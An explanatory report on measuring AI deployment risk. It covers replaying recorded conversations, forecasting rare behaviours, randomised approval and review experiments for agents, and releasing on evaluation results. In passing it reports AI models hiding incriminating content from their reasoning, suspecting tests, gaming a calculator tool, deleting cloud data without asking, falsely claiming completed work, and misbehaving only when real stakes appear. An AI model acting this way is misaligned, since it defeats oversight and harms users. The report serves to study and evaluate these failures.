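Each simulation ends after one response, so the user never reacts to it. If a model gradually leads a user into harmful dependence, a replay can detect this only when the recorded conversation had already reached that point with the old model. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several exchanges, but this may be because the simulated users were not realistic enough or the 20 categories mostly concern single responses.

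Old conversations also contain no requests for tools that did not yet exist. The sample includes conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, but excludes Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and software that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

If a grader makes the same mistakes before and after release, comparing forecasts with outcomes will not reveal them. If it catches only half of all cases, for example, the forecast and the measured rate can both be 10 per 100,000 while the true rate is 20. When checking for misaligned behaviour, graders also read the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, says that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A model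 that hid its intentions better could look safer in both the forecast and the rate measured after release.

The check is also possible only for released models. If the developer decides not to release a model because of an alarming forecast, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right, which is the selective labels problem again. If the developer fixes the problem before release, the forecast no longer describes the model that people use.

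### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a substitute, the public dataset WildChat. Its creators gave people free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each complete 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

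Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without that reasoning, the mean error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

In a companion study with more models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that replaying WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, even though the model that wrote the original answers did not do this. But prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to tool use as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

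Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies by how often a judge model found anything misaligned. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, which uses artificial high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. A model's behaviour in ordinary chats may reveal something about how it behaves in extreme situations. Both rankings may instead reflect common faults, such as poor refusals and invented facts, in which case neither is much help in predicting rare disasters. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. The judge was an OpenAI model, so it may have favoured OpenAI's models.

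### Behaviours too rare to sample

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a sample of a million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 10%

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of must be more common than that to be detected. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 conversations and concluded that no new kind of misalignment occurred more often than about 3 times in 100,000. A behaviour that common should appear about 20 times in the sample, and they assumed that the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. Their evidence that the audit is sensitive enough comes from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which it would have found before GPT-5.1's release.

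They suggest looking for rarer failures by replaying more of the dangerous conversations and then correcting for the skewed sample, much as in the earlier calculation for database deletions. But this requires knowing which kinds of conversations are dangerous.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from queries that did not produce the behaviour they want to predict. For each query, they estimate the "elicitation probability", the chance that the model responds with that behaviour. A query with a chance of one in 1,000 is far more worrying than one with a chance of one in a billion, even if neither produces the behaviour in a test. The researchers measure how quickly queries become rarer as this probability rises, and extend the pattern beyond the highest probability in their sample.

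A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows the idea:

| Elicitation probability above | Share of queries | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 1,000 | test |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | test |
| 10% | 1 in 1 million | extrapolation |

A test of 100,000 queries could fill in the first three rows, though the third would depend on a single query. If the pattern continues, about ten of the first 10 million queries after release will have more than a 10% chance of producing the behaviour, and the test would probably contain none of them.

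Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger sets of queries and could predict how often high-risk queries would appear even when the test had contained none. Forecasts from a log-normal curve moderately underestimated the most extreme probabilities, and so severely underestimated how often they would occur. Forecasts from a curve with a "Gumbel" tail, which comes from the statistics of extreme values, were much more accurate. For this check they measured the probability of particular keywords, because the probabilities of complete harmful answers were very small. A keyword is a convenient stand-in, but a response can contain it without doing any harm.

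*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates each query's risk more efficiently and applies the method to the worst query that a deployed model will receive. If a share s of queries have a risk above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n independent queries exceeds it is 1 − (1 − s)^n. In the example above, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the first million queries has a risk above 10%.

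These methods assume that queries after release resemble those in the test and that risk rises smoothly from ordinary queries to extreme ones. An agent that misbehaves only when it sees proof of a real payment might have a negligible chance of misbehaving on every test query and a high chance once it sees that proof, with no intermediate cases to extrapolate from. Williams and colleagues similarly warn that old conversations may not elicit failures that new tools make possible.

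### Keeping score

Grading developers on their forecasts is an older idea than deployment simulation. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024) proposed "prediction evaluations" for the research organisation GovAI. In Chan's example, a regulator takes a developer's test results, designs further tests and describes them to the developer, who can't run them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each task, and the regulator compares the predictions with the results. If the developer does little better than chance, the regulator might demand more testing or block the release.

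Chan raises the objection that simply running more tests might be easier than adopting the proposal. Developers might also exaggerate every risk if a regulator punished underestimates of danger more heavily than overestimates because underestimates do society more harm.

Deployment simulation improves on Chan's example by scoring forecasts of real use instead of forecasts of other tests. It is weaker in that OpenAI chose the categories, made the forecasts and graded the results itself. Chan also suggests comparing a developer's forecasts with those of a control group that knows only basic facts about the model. Predicting "no change" is a similarly low standard, and the GPT-5.4 forecasts did not clearly meet it.

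Evidence of how accurate these forecasts are has been slow to build up. OpenAI included experimental estimates in its system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. But according to the GPT-5.6 card, the simulation had since changed too much to fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened after release.

The same card forecasts changes by comparing two simulations, one in which 5.6 Sol completes GPT-5.5's conversations and one in which GPT-5.5 completes its own, so that errors common to both cancel out. It predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and that false claims of completed work would fall by about 30%. The card used a significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so some of the predicted changes may be due to chance. When GPT-5.5 completed its own conversations, the median environment error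 was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

For coding work inside OpenAI, the simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use showed increases of similar size. This supports the method, although some of the replayed tasks came from an earlier version of Sol that staff were already using, so the simulation was not purely a forecast from GPT-5.5's data.

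OpenAI used the method again for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the system card's contents list a forecast only for internal coding, not for ChatGPT. On 54,218 replayed tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned or worse, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was still fairly convincing.

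However, Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from a mix of models, so the simulation may not be the only reason for the higher rates. In tasks where neither model's reasoning showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, though either model may have suspected a test without showing it.

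## How can randomised experiments measure the effect of a deployment choice?

Replaying recorded conversations can forecast the effect of a new model, but not of a new approval rule. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) explain in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* that analysts can replay old data only if they understand every step between the change and the outcome well enough to rerun it. For other changes, the researchers propose randomising part of the running system, recording the random choices and reweighting the results.

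Their system placed adverts on the result pages of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They described it with a structural causal model of eight equations, running from the user's query to the revenue. Microsoft's engineers had designed most of the functions in these equations, but nobody could write down the function that determines clicks from the user's intention and the page of adverts. Changing how the system scores adverts replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged, so it is an intervention in Pearl's sense.

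### Reweighting logged decisions

Let x be what the system knows before a decision, a the decision and y the outcome. As in the derivation of the adjustment formula, the probability of a case is P(x) × P(a | x) × P(y | x, a). A new decision rule changes only the middle factor, from P(a | x) to P\*(a | x). Each case is therefore more or less likely under the new rule by a factor of

w = P\*(a | x) / P(a | x)

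The average outcome under the new rule follows from n logged cases:

Σ y × P\*(x, a, y) = Σ y × w × P(x, a, y) ≈ (1/n) Σ wᵢyᵢ

This is called importance weighting, and using it to judge one rule from data collected under another is a form of off-policy evaluation. The unknown factor P(y | x, a), which describes how people and the world react, cancels out of the weight, so the analyst needs only the probability of each decision under the old and new rules.

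Suppose the company behind the hypothetical coding agent requires approval in a randomly chosen 80% of risky sessions and 20% of ordinary ones. It wants to predict what would happen if it required approval only for risky tasks, and what would happen if it never required approval.

| Session | Number | Unsafe actions | Weight, approval for risky tasks only | Weight, no approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
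| Ordinary, approval off | 800 | 16 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Ordinary, approval on | 200 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Risky, approval off | 200 | 40 | 0 | 5 |
| Risky, approval on | 800 | 80 | 1.25 | 0 |

- approval for risky tasks only: (16 × 1.25 + 80 × 1.25) / 2,000 = 6%
- no approval: (16 × 1.25 + 40 × 5) / 2,000 = 11%

The adjustment formula gave the same answers earlier, but it required the company to have recorded every confounder. In the randomised experiment, the company assigned the deployment choice at random with known probabilities, so a hidden confounder can't bias the result.

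The 95% margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points for the 6% forecast and 3.1 points for the 11% forecast. Abolishing approval departs further from the logged rule, so its forecast depends mostly on 40 unsafe actions that count five times each. If the software had switched approval off in only 1% of risky sessions, each of those actions would count 100 times and the margin would be about 14 points.

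Bottou and colleagues deal with very large weights by discarding the cases that have them and calculating how much those cases could affect the result. In the 1% version, the company would discard the risky sessions that ran without approval. Ordinary tasks contribute 1 percentage point to the overall rate, and risky tasks, which are half of the total, could contribute anything from 0 to 50. The rate without approval is then somewhere between 1% and 51%, before sampling error. To narrow this range, the company would have to switch approval off more often for risky tasks, because collecting more sessions of the same kind would not help.

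### The test at Bing

Bing showed an advert above its search results only if the advert's score passed a minimum, called the "reserve". For five weeks, Bottou and colleagues multiplied the reserves on part of the traffic by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74. They used 22 million result pages to estimate the number of adverts, clicks and dollars per page at other reserve levels. They also lowered the reserves by about 18% on a separate, equally large share of traffic, and the measured results closely matched the estimates.

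The randomness cost little. Compared with ordinary traffic, it slightly increased the number of prominent adverts, but clicks and revenue did not differ significantly.

The researchers also used their knowledge of the system to make accurate estimates for a wider range of changes from the same data. Users see the adverts on a page but not the scores behind them, so two reserves that produce the same page must lead to the same clicks. The researchers could therefore weight each case by the probability of its page rather than the probability of its exact reserve. Similarly, if a coding session contains no command that could need approval, its outcome counts equally under every approval rule.

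The estimates leave out slower reactions by users and advertisers. Bottou and colleagues randomised individual page views rather than people, and estimated what would have happened if neither group had reacted to the change. But advertisers might change their bids, and users who see too many irrelevant adverts might learn to ignore them. The check on separate traffic couldn't detect these reactions because it also varied individual page views.

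### Why long runs are harder

A coding agent may make dozens of decisions in one run, and the run's weight is the product of the weights at each decision. Suppose a coin flip decided whether to review each of ten tool calls in a run. The next table gives the effective sample size when 2,280 such runs are used to evaluate rules with other probabilities of review.

| Chance of review at each call under the new rule | Average squared weight | Effective sample size |
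|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 1 | 2,280 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1,540 |
| 75% | 9.3 | 245 |
| 100% | 1,024 | 2 |

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem and proposed weighting the situations that an agent reaches instead of whole runs. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out when this can succeed. If the process can change over time, off-policy evaluation is feasible only for rules similar to the one that produced the data. If the next situation always depends in the same way on the present situation and action alone, it is also feasible for very different rules. The second condition helps little in practice, because a language model bases each action on its entire history, which almost never repeats exactly.

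### Flipping the coin inside a run

Sawarni and colleagues instead study one review at a time. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, the software records the proposal and everything that came before it. It then chooses at random whether to send the call to a reviewer or run it directly, and the agent carries on.

Accurately predicting which calls will go wrong does not ensure that reviewing them will improve results. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* describes an AI critic that scored 0.94 at telling failing runs from successful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the critic was allowed to intervene, its effect ranged from no change in the success rate to a 26-point fall, because it also disrupted runs that would have succeeded.

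If a company randomises whole runs, reviewing every call in half of them and none in the other half, the difference in outcomes measures the value of reviewing everything. It doesn't show whether the benefit came from checking cancellations or address look-ups, and the company may have time to check only one of them. Counting the reviews in each run doesn't help, because a struggling agent may make more calls and so receive more reviews.

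Randomising whole runs is the right design for a choice that stays fixed throughout a session. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, uses this design for its Agent Arena leaderboard. It randomly assigns a model to run the agent on real users' own work, then estimates each model's effect on outcomes such as whether users approve of the result.

Another option is to rewind a finished run to one step and let the agent continue from there. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that redrawing one random step also redraws all the later ones, so a different ending may be due to chance in those later steps. Rewinding also requires an environment that researchers can restore, which rules out most live systems.

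### Three effects of a review

Sawarni and colleagues define the effect of a review at a point with history h as

b(h; π) = E[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | h]

Y(1; π) is the final outcome if this call gets a review and rule π decides about all later ones, and Y(0; π) is the outcome if this call runs directly. They estimate three quantities:

- the effect of one review when a coin still decides about later reviews;
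- the effect of one review when no others follow;
- the gain from a rule applied throughout the run, such as "review every cancellation", compared with never reviewing.

In an invented example, a customer-support agent proposes to cancel an order. The task succeeds if the agent picks the right order, which it does 50% of the time without a review and 90% with one. Otherwise, it proposes a repair, which works 20% of the time without a review and 80% with one.

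| Comparison | Success rates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Review the cancellation, coin decides about the repair | 95% against 75% | +20 points |
| Review the cancellation, never the repair | 92% against 60% | +32 points |
| Review the repair, in runs that reach it | 80% against 20% | +60 points |
| Review both, against reviewing neither | 98% against 60% | +38 points |

Effects measured one at a time don't simply add up, because a review changes which later decisions the agent faces. Adding 32 and 60 gives a gain of 92 points, which is impossible for an agent that already succeeds 60% of the time. Once somebody reviews the cancellation, only 10% of runs need a repair, so the correct sum is 32 + 0.1 × 60 = 38. The 10% is the repair rate under the new rule. In the experiment, where half of the cancellations had no review, 30% of runs reached a repair.

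### How the estimates work

To estimate the effect of one review when later reviews are left to chance, researchers could compare success rates after reviewed and unreviewed calls. Sawarni and colleagues get a more precise estimate with "augmented inverse probability weighting". They train a statistical model on other runs to predict the chance of success from the history, with and without a review. They then take the difference between the two predictions and add a correction for the model's error.

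Say the model predicts 70% with a review and 60% without. If the call gets a review and the run succeeds, the call's score is

0.10 + (1 − 0.70) / 0.5 = 0.70

If the run fails, the score is 0.10 + (0 − 0.70) / 0.5 = −1.30, where 0.5 is the coin's probability of choosing a review. For a call that runs directly, the correction uses the 60% prediction and is subtracted instead of added. Averaged over many calls, the corrections remove any bias the predictions would add to the estimate, so a poor model only makes the estimate noisier.

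Assigning the deployment choice to each run by coin flip requires few assumptions. The coin flip guarantees positivity, meaning that every run has a chance of receiving each option, but one run must also not affect another. Simulated runs easily meet this second requirement, but runs that share a queue for human reviewers would not.

The other two quantities are harder to estimate, because a run of ten calls has only about a one in 1,000 chance of containing no reviews. Sawarni and colleagues use a "structural nested mean model", which assumes a formula for the effect of a review. In their customer-support experiment, the formula adds contributions from 24 inputs, such as which tool the agent proposes and whether an earlier call returned an error. The contributions can differ between four phases of the task.

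The method then works backwards from the end of the run. In the cancellation example, it would estimate that reviewing a repair has an effect of 0.6, and subtract 0.6 from the outcome of every run with a reviewed repair. That lowers the average outcome from 0.95 to 0.92 after a reviewed cancellation, and from 0.75 to 0.60 after an unreviewed one. The difference of 0.32 is the effect of reviewing the cancellation when no review follows.

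To evaluate a rule, the researchers adjust each run's outcome wherever the coin flip and the rule gave different decisions. Every run therefore adds information about the rule, even if it didn't follow the rule throughout. The adjustment relies on a formula that estimates the benefit of a review in given circumstances. If the benefit depends on a combination of circumstances that the formula leaves out, the estimates and their margins of error can be wrong, even though the decisions were random.

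### What the reviews achieved

Sawarni and colleagues ran 228 customer-support tasks from τ-bench Retail ten times with each of two agents, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. The reviewer, a stronger model named GPT-6 Luna, could approve a call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer.

For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls increased success both when they looked something up and when they changed an order. The 95% intervals for the effect of reviewing individual tools were above zero for cancelling orders and changing items, but included zero for changing payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing look-ups had almost no effect on average, but reviewing look-ups of account details helped.

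To check the formula-based method, the researchers then wrote nine rules, each requiring a review for one group of calls, and ran GPT-5 nano 456 times under each rule. The direct measurements and the formula-based estimates both showed a gain for all nine rules, and their 95% intervals overlapped every time. The directly measured gain fell inside the formula-based interval for eight of the nine.

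This is encouraging, since 2,280 randomised runs gave usable answers about nine rules that took 4,104 runs to test directly, not counting the runs without reviews. However, overlapping intervals are only a weak test of whether the two methods agree. When the success rate is near 50%, 456 runs measure it only to within about 4.6 points, so the methods could disagree by several points without anyone noticing.

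The second benchmark, ToolSandbox, gives an agent tasks on a simulated phone and scores how closely it meets each task's requirements. Using 3,096 runs per agent, Sawarni and colleagues estimated the effect of reviewing tool calls in 49 overlapping groups. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls involving time and calculations raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points when later reviews were random (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing calls that convert a date into a timestamp raised the score by an estimated 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6).

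The timestamp result may be partly luck. If reviews had no effect, we would still expect about two or three of 49 such intervals to exclude zero. The researchers did not correct for this, and recommend confirming promising results in a new experiment with the comparison chosen in advance. They also chose the form of their ToolSandbox formula after looking at diagnostics from the data, and the intervals for the other two quantities do not account for that choice.

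They used the same design on a third benchmark, ImpossibleBench, and found that a coding agent's likelihood of breaking its task's rules also depended on the state of the work.

### Simulated customers and artificial reviewers

Random assignment ensures a fair comparison inside the experiment, but another AI model, GPT-4.1 mini, played the customers. *UserProxyBench* (2026) warns that a simulated user who reveals information too early, invents facts or stops early changes the task the agent has to solve.

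Two studies had real people play the customer on τ-bench. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave complete information at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

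Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first changed only the model that played the customer. The same agent's success rate on retail tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. They then had people in the United States play the customer on 18 tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rates with simulated customers were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The agent's success rate averaged 45.2% with people, close to the 50% in simulation, but the two differed widely at particular levels of difficulty. With people, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks it had never solved in simulation, and in 39.0% of attempts at tasks it had solved there 60% of the time.

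Some of that pattern would appear even without real people, because the researchers graded each task's difficulty from only five simulated runs. If the agent failed a task all five times partly through bad luck, it will tend to do better next time. The agent also succeeded for 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that this effect can't explain.

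These studies measured success rates and did not measure the effect of reviews. Simulated customers could bias estimates of that effect in either direction. A simulated customer who provides every detail at once leaves the reviewer fewer mistakes to catch, which would make reviews look less useful than they are with people. That customer also answers the reviewer's questions clearly, which would make reviews look more useful. Repeating the random assignment with a few hundred real customers would show the direction of any bias for one product.

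GPT-6 Luna also differs from the reviewers in many products. It reasoned at length about every call, did not tire and could write a better call itself, whereas users who approve commands often just click yes or no. The agents were small models, and Sawarni and colleagues say it is unknown whether stronger agents would benefit less from reviews.

As with approval notices, retraining the agent under the new rule may change its behaviour. It might rely on the reviewer's corrections and check its own work less, so the developer would have to repeat the experiment after retraining.

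### Experiments on real users

An A/B test randomly assigns real users to the old or new version of a product. A staged release, which first gives a change to a small share of users, works the same way if the developer chooses those users at random and compares them with everyone else over the same period. If the first users are volunteers, they may differ from other users, as the people who opted in to Claude Code's auto mode may have. Comparing results before and after the change is also unreliable. At Bing, clicks normally varied much more over a day than between two versions of the advertising system.

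The developer must also decide what to randomise. If colleagues share reviewers or learn from each other, approval in one session can affect other sessions, so it's better to randomise whole teams. In the jobseeker trial that Liu and colleagues describe, the researchers randomised caseworkers rather than jobseekers.

Experimenting on real users removes the doubts about simulated ones, but it is slow. Bottou and colleagues say that an experiment typically takes a couple of months and that engineers must fully build the change first. They also found that Bing probably couldn't randomise users and advertisers at the same time, because each auction involves several advertisers.

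An experiment must be very large to detect a change in the rate of a rare harm. The table shows how many sessions each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a new rule that halves the rate of harm, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Rate under the old rule | Rate under the new rule | Sessions per group |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 5.5% | 390 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
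| 2 in a million | 1 in a million | 23.5 million |

If the harm in the last row is a deleted customer database, the test itself would involve about 70 deletions. An experiment on real users measures harm by letting it happen, so it is acceptable only if the harm is small, quickly visible, and possible to undo or compensate for. The experiment is harder to justify if the victims never agreed to use the product.

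A company can still randomise where either assignment is acceptable. Bottou and colleagues similarly left some advertising rules out of their experiments because they were known to attract fraud. The company in the approval example could add reviews at random to commands that now run without one, which would take only the reviewers' time. This would show whether to extend approval, but not what would happen if the company removed it from dangerous commands. For those, it could randomise approval in a disposable copy of the system and accept the doubts about realism.

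Starting with a small share of users limits the damage from frequent, mild failures, because the developer can stop after the first few, but it gives little protection against a rare disaster. If a change reaches 1% of users and causes no serious incident in 100,000 sessions, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a full release with 10 million sessions a week could still cause about 300 serious incidents a week.

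## Can a change be released on evaluation results alone?

An A/B test takes days or weeks, while an evaluation on a fixed set of tasks takes hours. Developers who keep changing a product's prompts or models would like to skip the A/B test when the evaluation result is good enough. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) works out what a company must know to do this safely. Schultzberg works at Spotify, which reports in *The Judgment Gap* that it ran 520 experiments on its mobile home screen in 2025.

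The paper's running example is a customer-support agent. The evaluation measures how often the agent's replies solve a customer's problem correctly and within company policy. The real outcome is how often customers get their problem solved without needing a human or coming back within seven days.

Suppose a new prompt raises the evaluation score by x points. Releasing it is a mistake if its effect on the real outcome, τ_Y, is zero or negative. The company therefore needs to know

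P(τ_Y ≤ 0 | evaluation gain = x)

When a change raises the evaluation score by x, the company needs to know the probability that it will fail to help customers, which is the share of all changes with that gain that fail to help. If this probability is below a chosen limit, such as 5%, the company can release the change. If the probability that the change helps is below the limit, the company can reject it. Otherwise it should run an A/B test. The company can't estimate these probabilities from a single past experiment. It needs a log of many past changes, with the effect of each on both the evaluation and the real outcome.

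### Four kinds of validity

Developers usually defend an evaluation with evidence about something else. Schultzberg distinguishes four claims:

| Kind of validity | Claim | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level | The grader judges single responses as people do | Agreement between grader and human labels |
| Cross-system | The evaluation ranks different models as people do | Comparison of a benchmark with human preferences |
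| Unit-level | A measure taken on each user accounts for a change's whole effect on that user's outcome | Both measured on the same users |
| Trial-level | A change's effect on the evaluation predicts its effect on the real outcome | Pairs of effects from many past changes |

Only trial-level validity, which Schultzberg calls trial-level surrogacy, gives the company the probability it needs. The other kinds of validity don't guarantee it or each other. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a comparison of 48 AI graders in which accuracy on single responses and accuracy in ranking systems could differ. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a video service whose grader agreed well with people about the quality of short explanations for its recommendations. This agreement didn't show that viewers benefited from having explanations,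 so the service ran a five-week A/B test, which found 0.3% more sessions in which people played something.

Trial-level surrogacy comes from medicine, where researchers may wait more than a decade to learn whether a cancer drug prolongs life and would like to use an earlier measure instead. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery. Patients whose tumours disappear by the time of surgery have less than half the risk of a relapse or similar event. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, the drugs' effects on how often tumours disappeared explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on such events.

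Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why this can happen. Patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures whatever the drug. A drug can also affect survival in other ways, such as through toxicity. And doctors may treat patients more aggressively if the tumour has not disappeared, which evens out the final results. The first reason is confounding, and it also applies to the support agent, because easy questions lead to both good grades and satisfied customers.

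### Why carrying the effect is not enough

It might seem that a measure must predict the effects of changes if it lies on the causal path and carries the whole effect. Schultzberg proves that it need not. In an invented version of the proof, the measure is the amount of detail in a coding agent's approval requests, and the outcome is how many errors reviewers catch. Four changes to the agent affect the outcome only through the detail:

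| Change | Effect on detail | Errors caught per unit of detail | Effect on errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Changes A and C add useful facts, while B and D add clutter that makes reviewers skim. Within each experiment, the version of the agent makes no difference once we know how much detail a reviewer saw. But a gain of 1 or 2 in detail is equally likely to help or harm.

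The reverse is also possible. Suppose every change improves the evaluation score and the real outcome by exactly the same amount, but the score has no influence on users:

- change → evaluation score
- change → real outcome

The score then predicts the effect of every change perfectly, even though no change produces its effect through the score. This fits a pre-release evaluation more naturally, since the evaluation runs on separate tasks that users never see.

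### Noise that hides a relationship

A company that looks for trial-level surrogacy in its logs may wrongly conclude that there is none. Both effects in each pair are estimates, one from a limited set of tasks and the other from a limited number of users. The noise increases the spread of each without making them vary together, so it weakens the correlation:

observed squared correlation = reliability of evaluation effects × reliability of outcome effects × true squared correlation

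Reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from real differences between changes. In the running example, true evaluation effects have a variance of 4 and the noise adds 1, so their reliability is 4/5 = 0.8. True outcome effects have a variance of 0.09 and the noise adds another 0.09, so their reliability is 0.5. If the true squared correlation is 0.6, the squared correlation in the logs will be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the evaluation will seem to explain 24% of the variation in outcomes when it explains 60%.

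The correction subtracts the known noise from each variance before calculating the correlation. This works if the two errors are independent. If the company grades the same conversations that its A/B test measures, one odd batch of customers can push both estimates in the same direction. In Schultzberg's simulation, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors made the corrected correlation 0.98 instead of 0.6.

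### Deriving the rule

To turn the corrected relationship into a rule, Schultzberg assumes that the true effects follow a bivariate normal distribution, in which each effect has a bell curve and the two are linearly related. Let μ_S and μ_Y be the average effects on the evaluation and the outcome, V_Y the variance of the outcome effects and C the covariance of the two effects. A is the variance of observed evaluation gains, including noise. For a change with an observed gain of x, the outcome effect then has

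mean m(x) = μ_Y + (C/A)(x − μ_S)

variance v = V_Y − C²/A

The risk of harm is exactly 5% where the mean lies 1.645 standard deviations above zero. Solving m(x) = 1.645√v for x gives

release threshold = μ_S + (1.645√v − μ_Y) × A/C

In the running example, the average change gains 0.5 points in the evaluation and 0.05 points in the real outcome. The other quantities are:

- C = √(0.6 × 4 × 0.09) = 0.465
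- A = 4 + 1 = 5
- v = 0.09 − 0.216/5 = 0.0468, so √v = 0.216

The threshold is therefore 0.5 + (0.356 − 0.05) × 5/0.465 = 3.79 points. Smaller gains leave a substantial risk:

| Evaluation gain | Probability that the change does not help |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 49% |
| 1 point | 33% |
| 2 points | 19% |
| 2.94 points | 10% |
| 3.79 points | 5% |

At the 5% limit, the company releases 7.1% of changes and rejects 2.5% without an A/B test. It still has to test the other 90%, even though the evaluation is good by ordinary standards. At a 10% limit, it releases 14% and rejects 6%. If the company ignored the noise in past A/B tests, the 5% threshold would rise to about 6.5 points, which only 0.4% of changes reach.

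These figures assume that the company knows the averages and variances exactly. When the company estimated them from a log of 100 past changes, one in five simulated logs led to a release rule under which more than 5% of released changes were harmful. With 400 past changes, this happened in 6% of logs.

### A grader that treats the versions differently

If an AI grader is equally accurate on the old and new versions, its mistakes only shrink the measured effect. Suppose the old support agent solves 63% of problems and the new one 65%, and the grader passes 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones. The measured rates are:

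- old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%
- new version: 0.90 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 60.25%

If the grader's error rates are the same for both versions, the true gain of 2 points is measured as 1.7. But if the new version's style makes the grader slightly less likely to pass its good replies, so that only 87% of them pass, the new version's measured rate is 58.3% and the improvement appears as a loss of 0.25 points. Grading more replies would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error. If the company knows only that the grader's error rates differ by up to 3 points between versions, the true effect could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

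Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, found that an automatic grader's error rate varied with the prompt being tested. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists under different prompts, and the grader marked unsupported claims. It scored well overall, with an F1 of 0.916 out of 1, but it wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of acceptable answers, depending on the prompt. With only 48 answers per prompt, chance could explain some of that range. One prompt appeared to raise unsupported claims by 9.3 points, but by only 2.3 when another AI model labelled the same cases. None of the three effects Crayton checked against the second model's labels changed sign.

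In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on exam questions and corrected both scores using a single set of grader error rates. In one subject, the correction produced a confident result in favour of the worse model because the grader was not equally accurate on both. The remedy is to have people label a sample of responses from each version.

### Outcomes that disappear once the rule is in force

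A company that adopts the rule stops running A/B tests on the changes it releases or rejects on evaluation results alone, so it no longer learns their real effects. This resembles the selective labels problem, except that the evaluation gain that determines each decision is on record. The company can therefore fit a line to the changes it still tests and extend it to larger gains, but it cannot check that the relationship stays linear. Schultzberg proves that the remaining data are compatible with any rate of harm among the changes released without a test.

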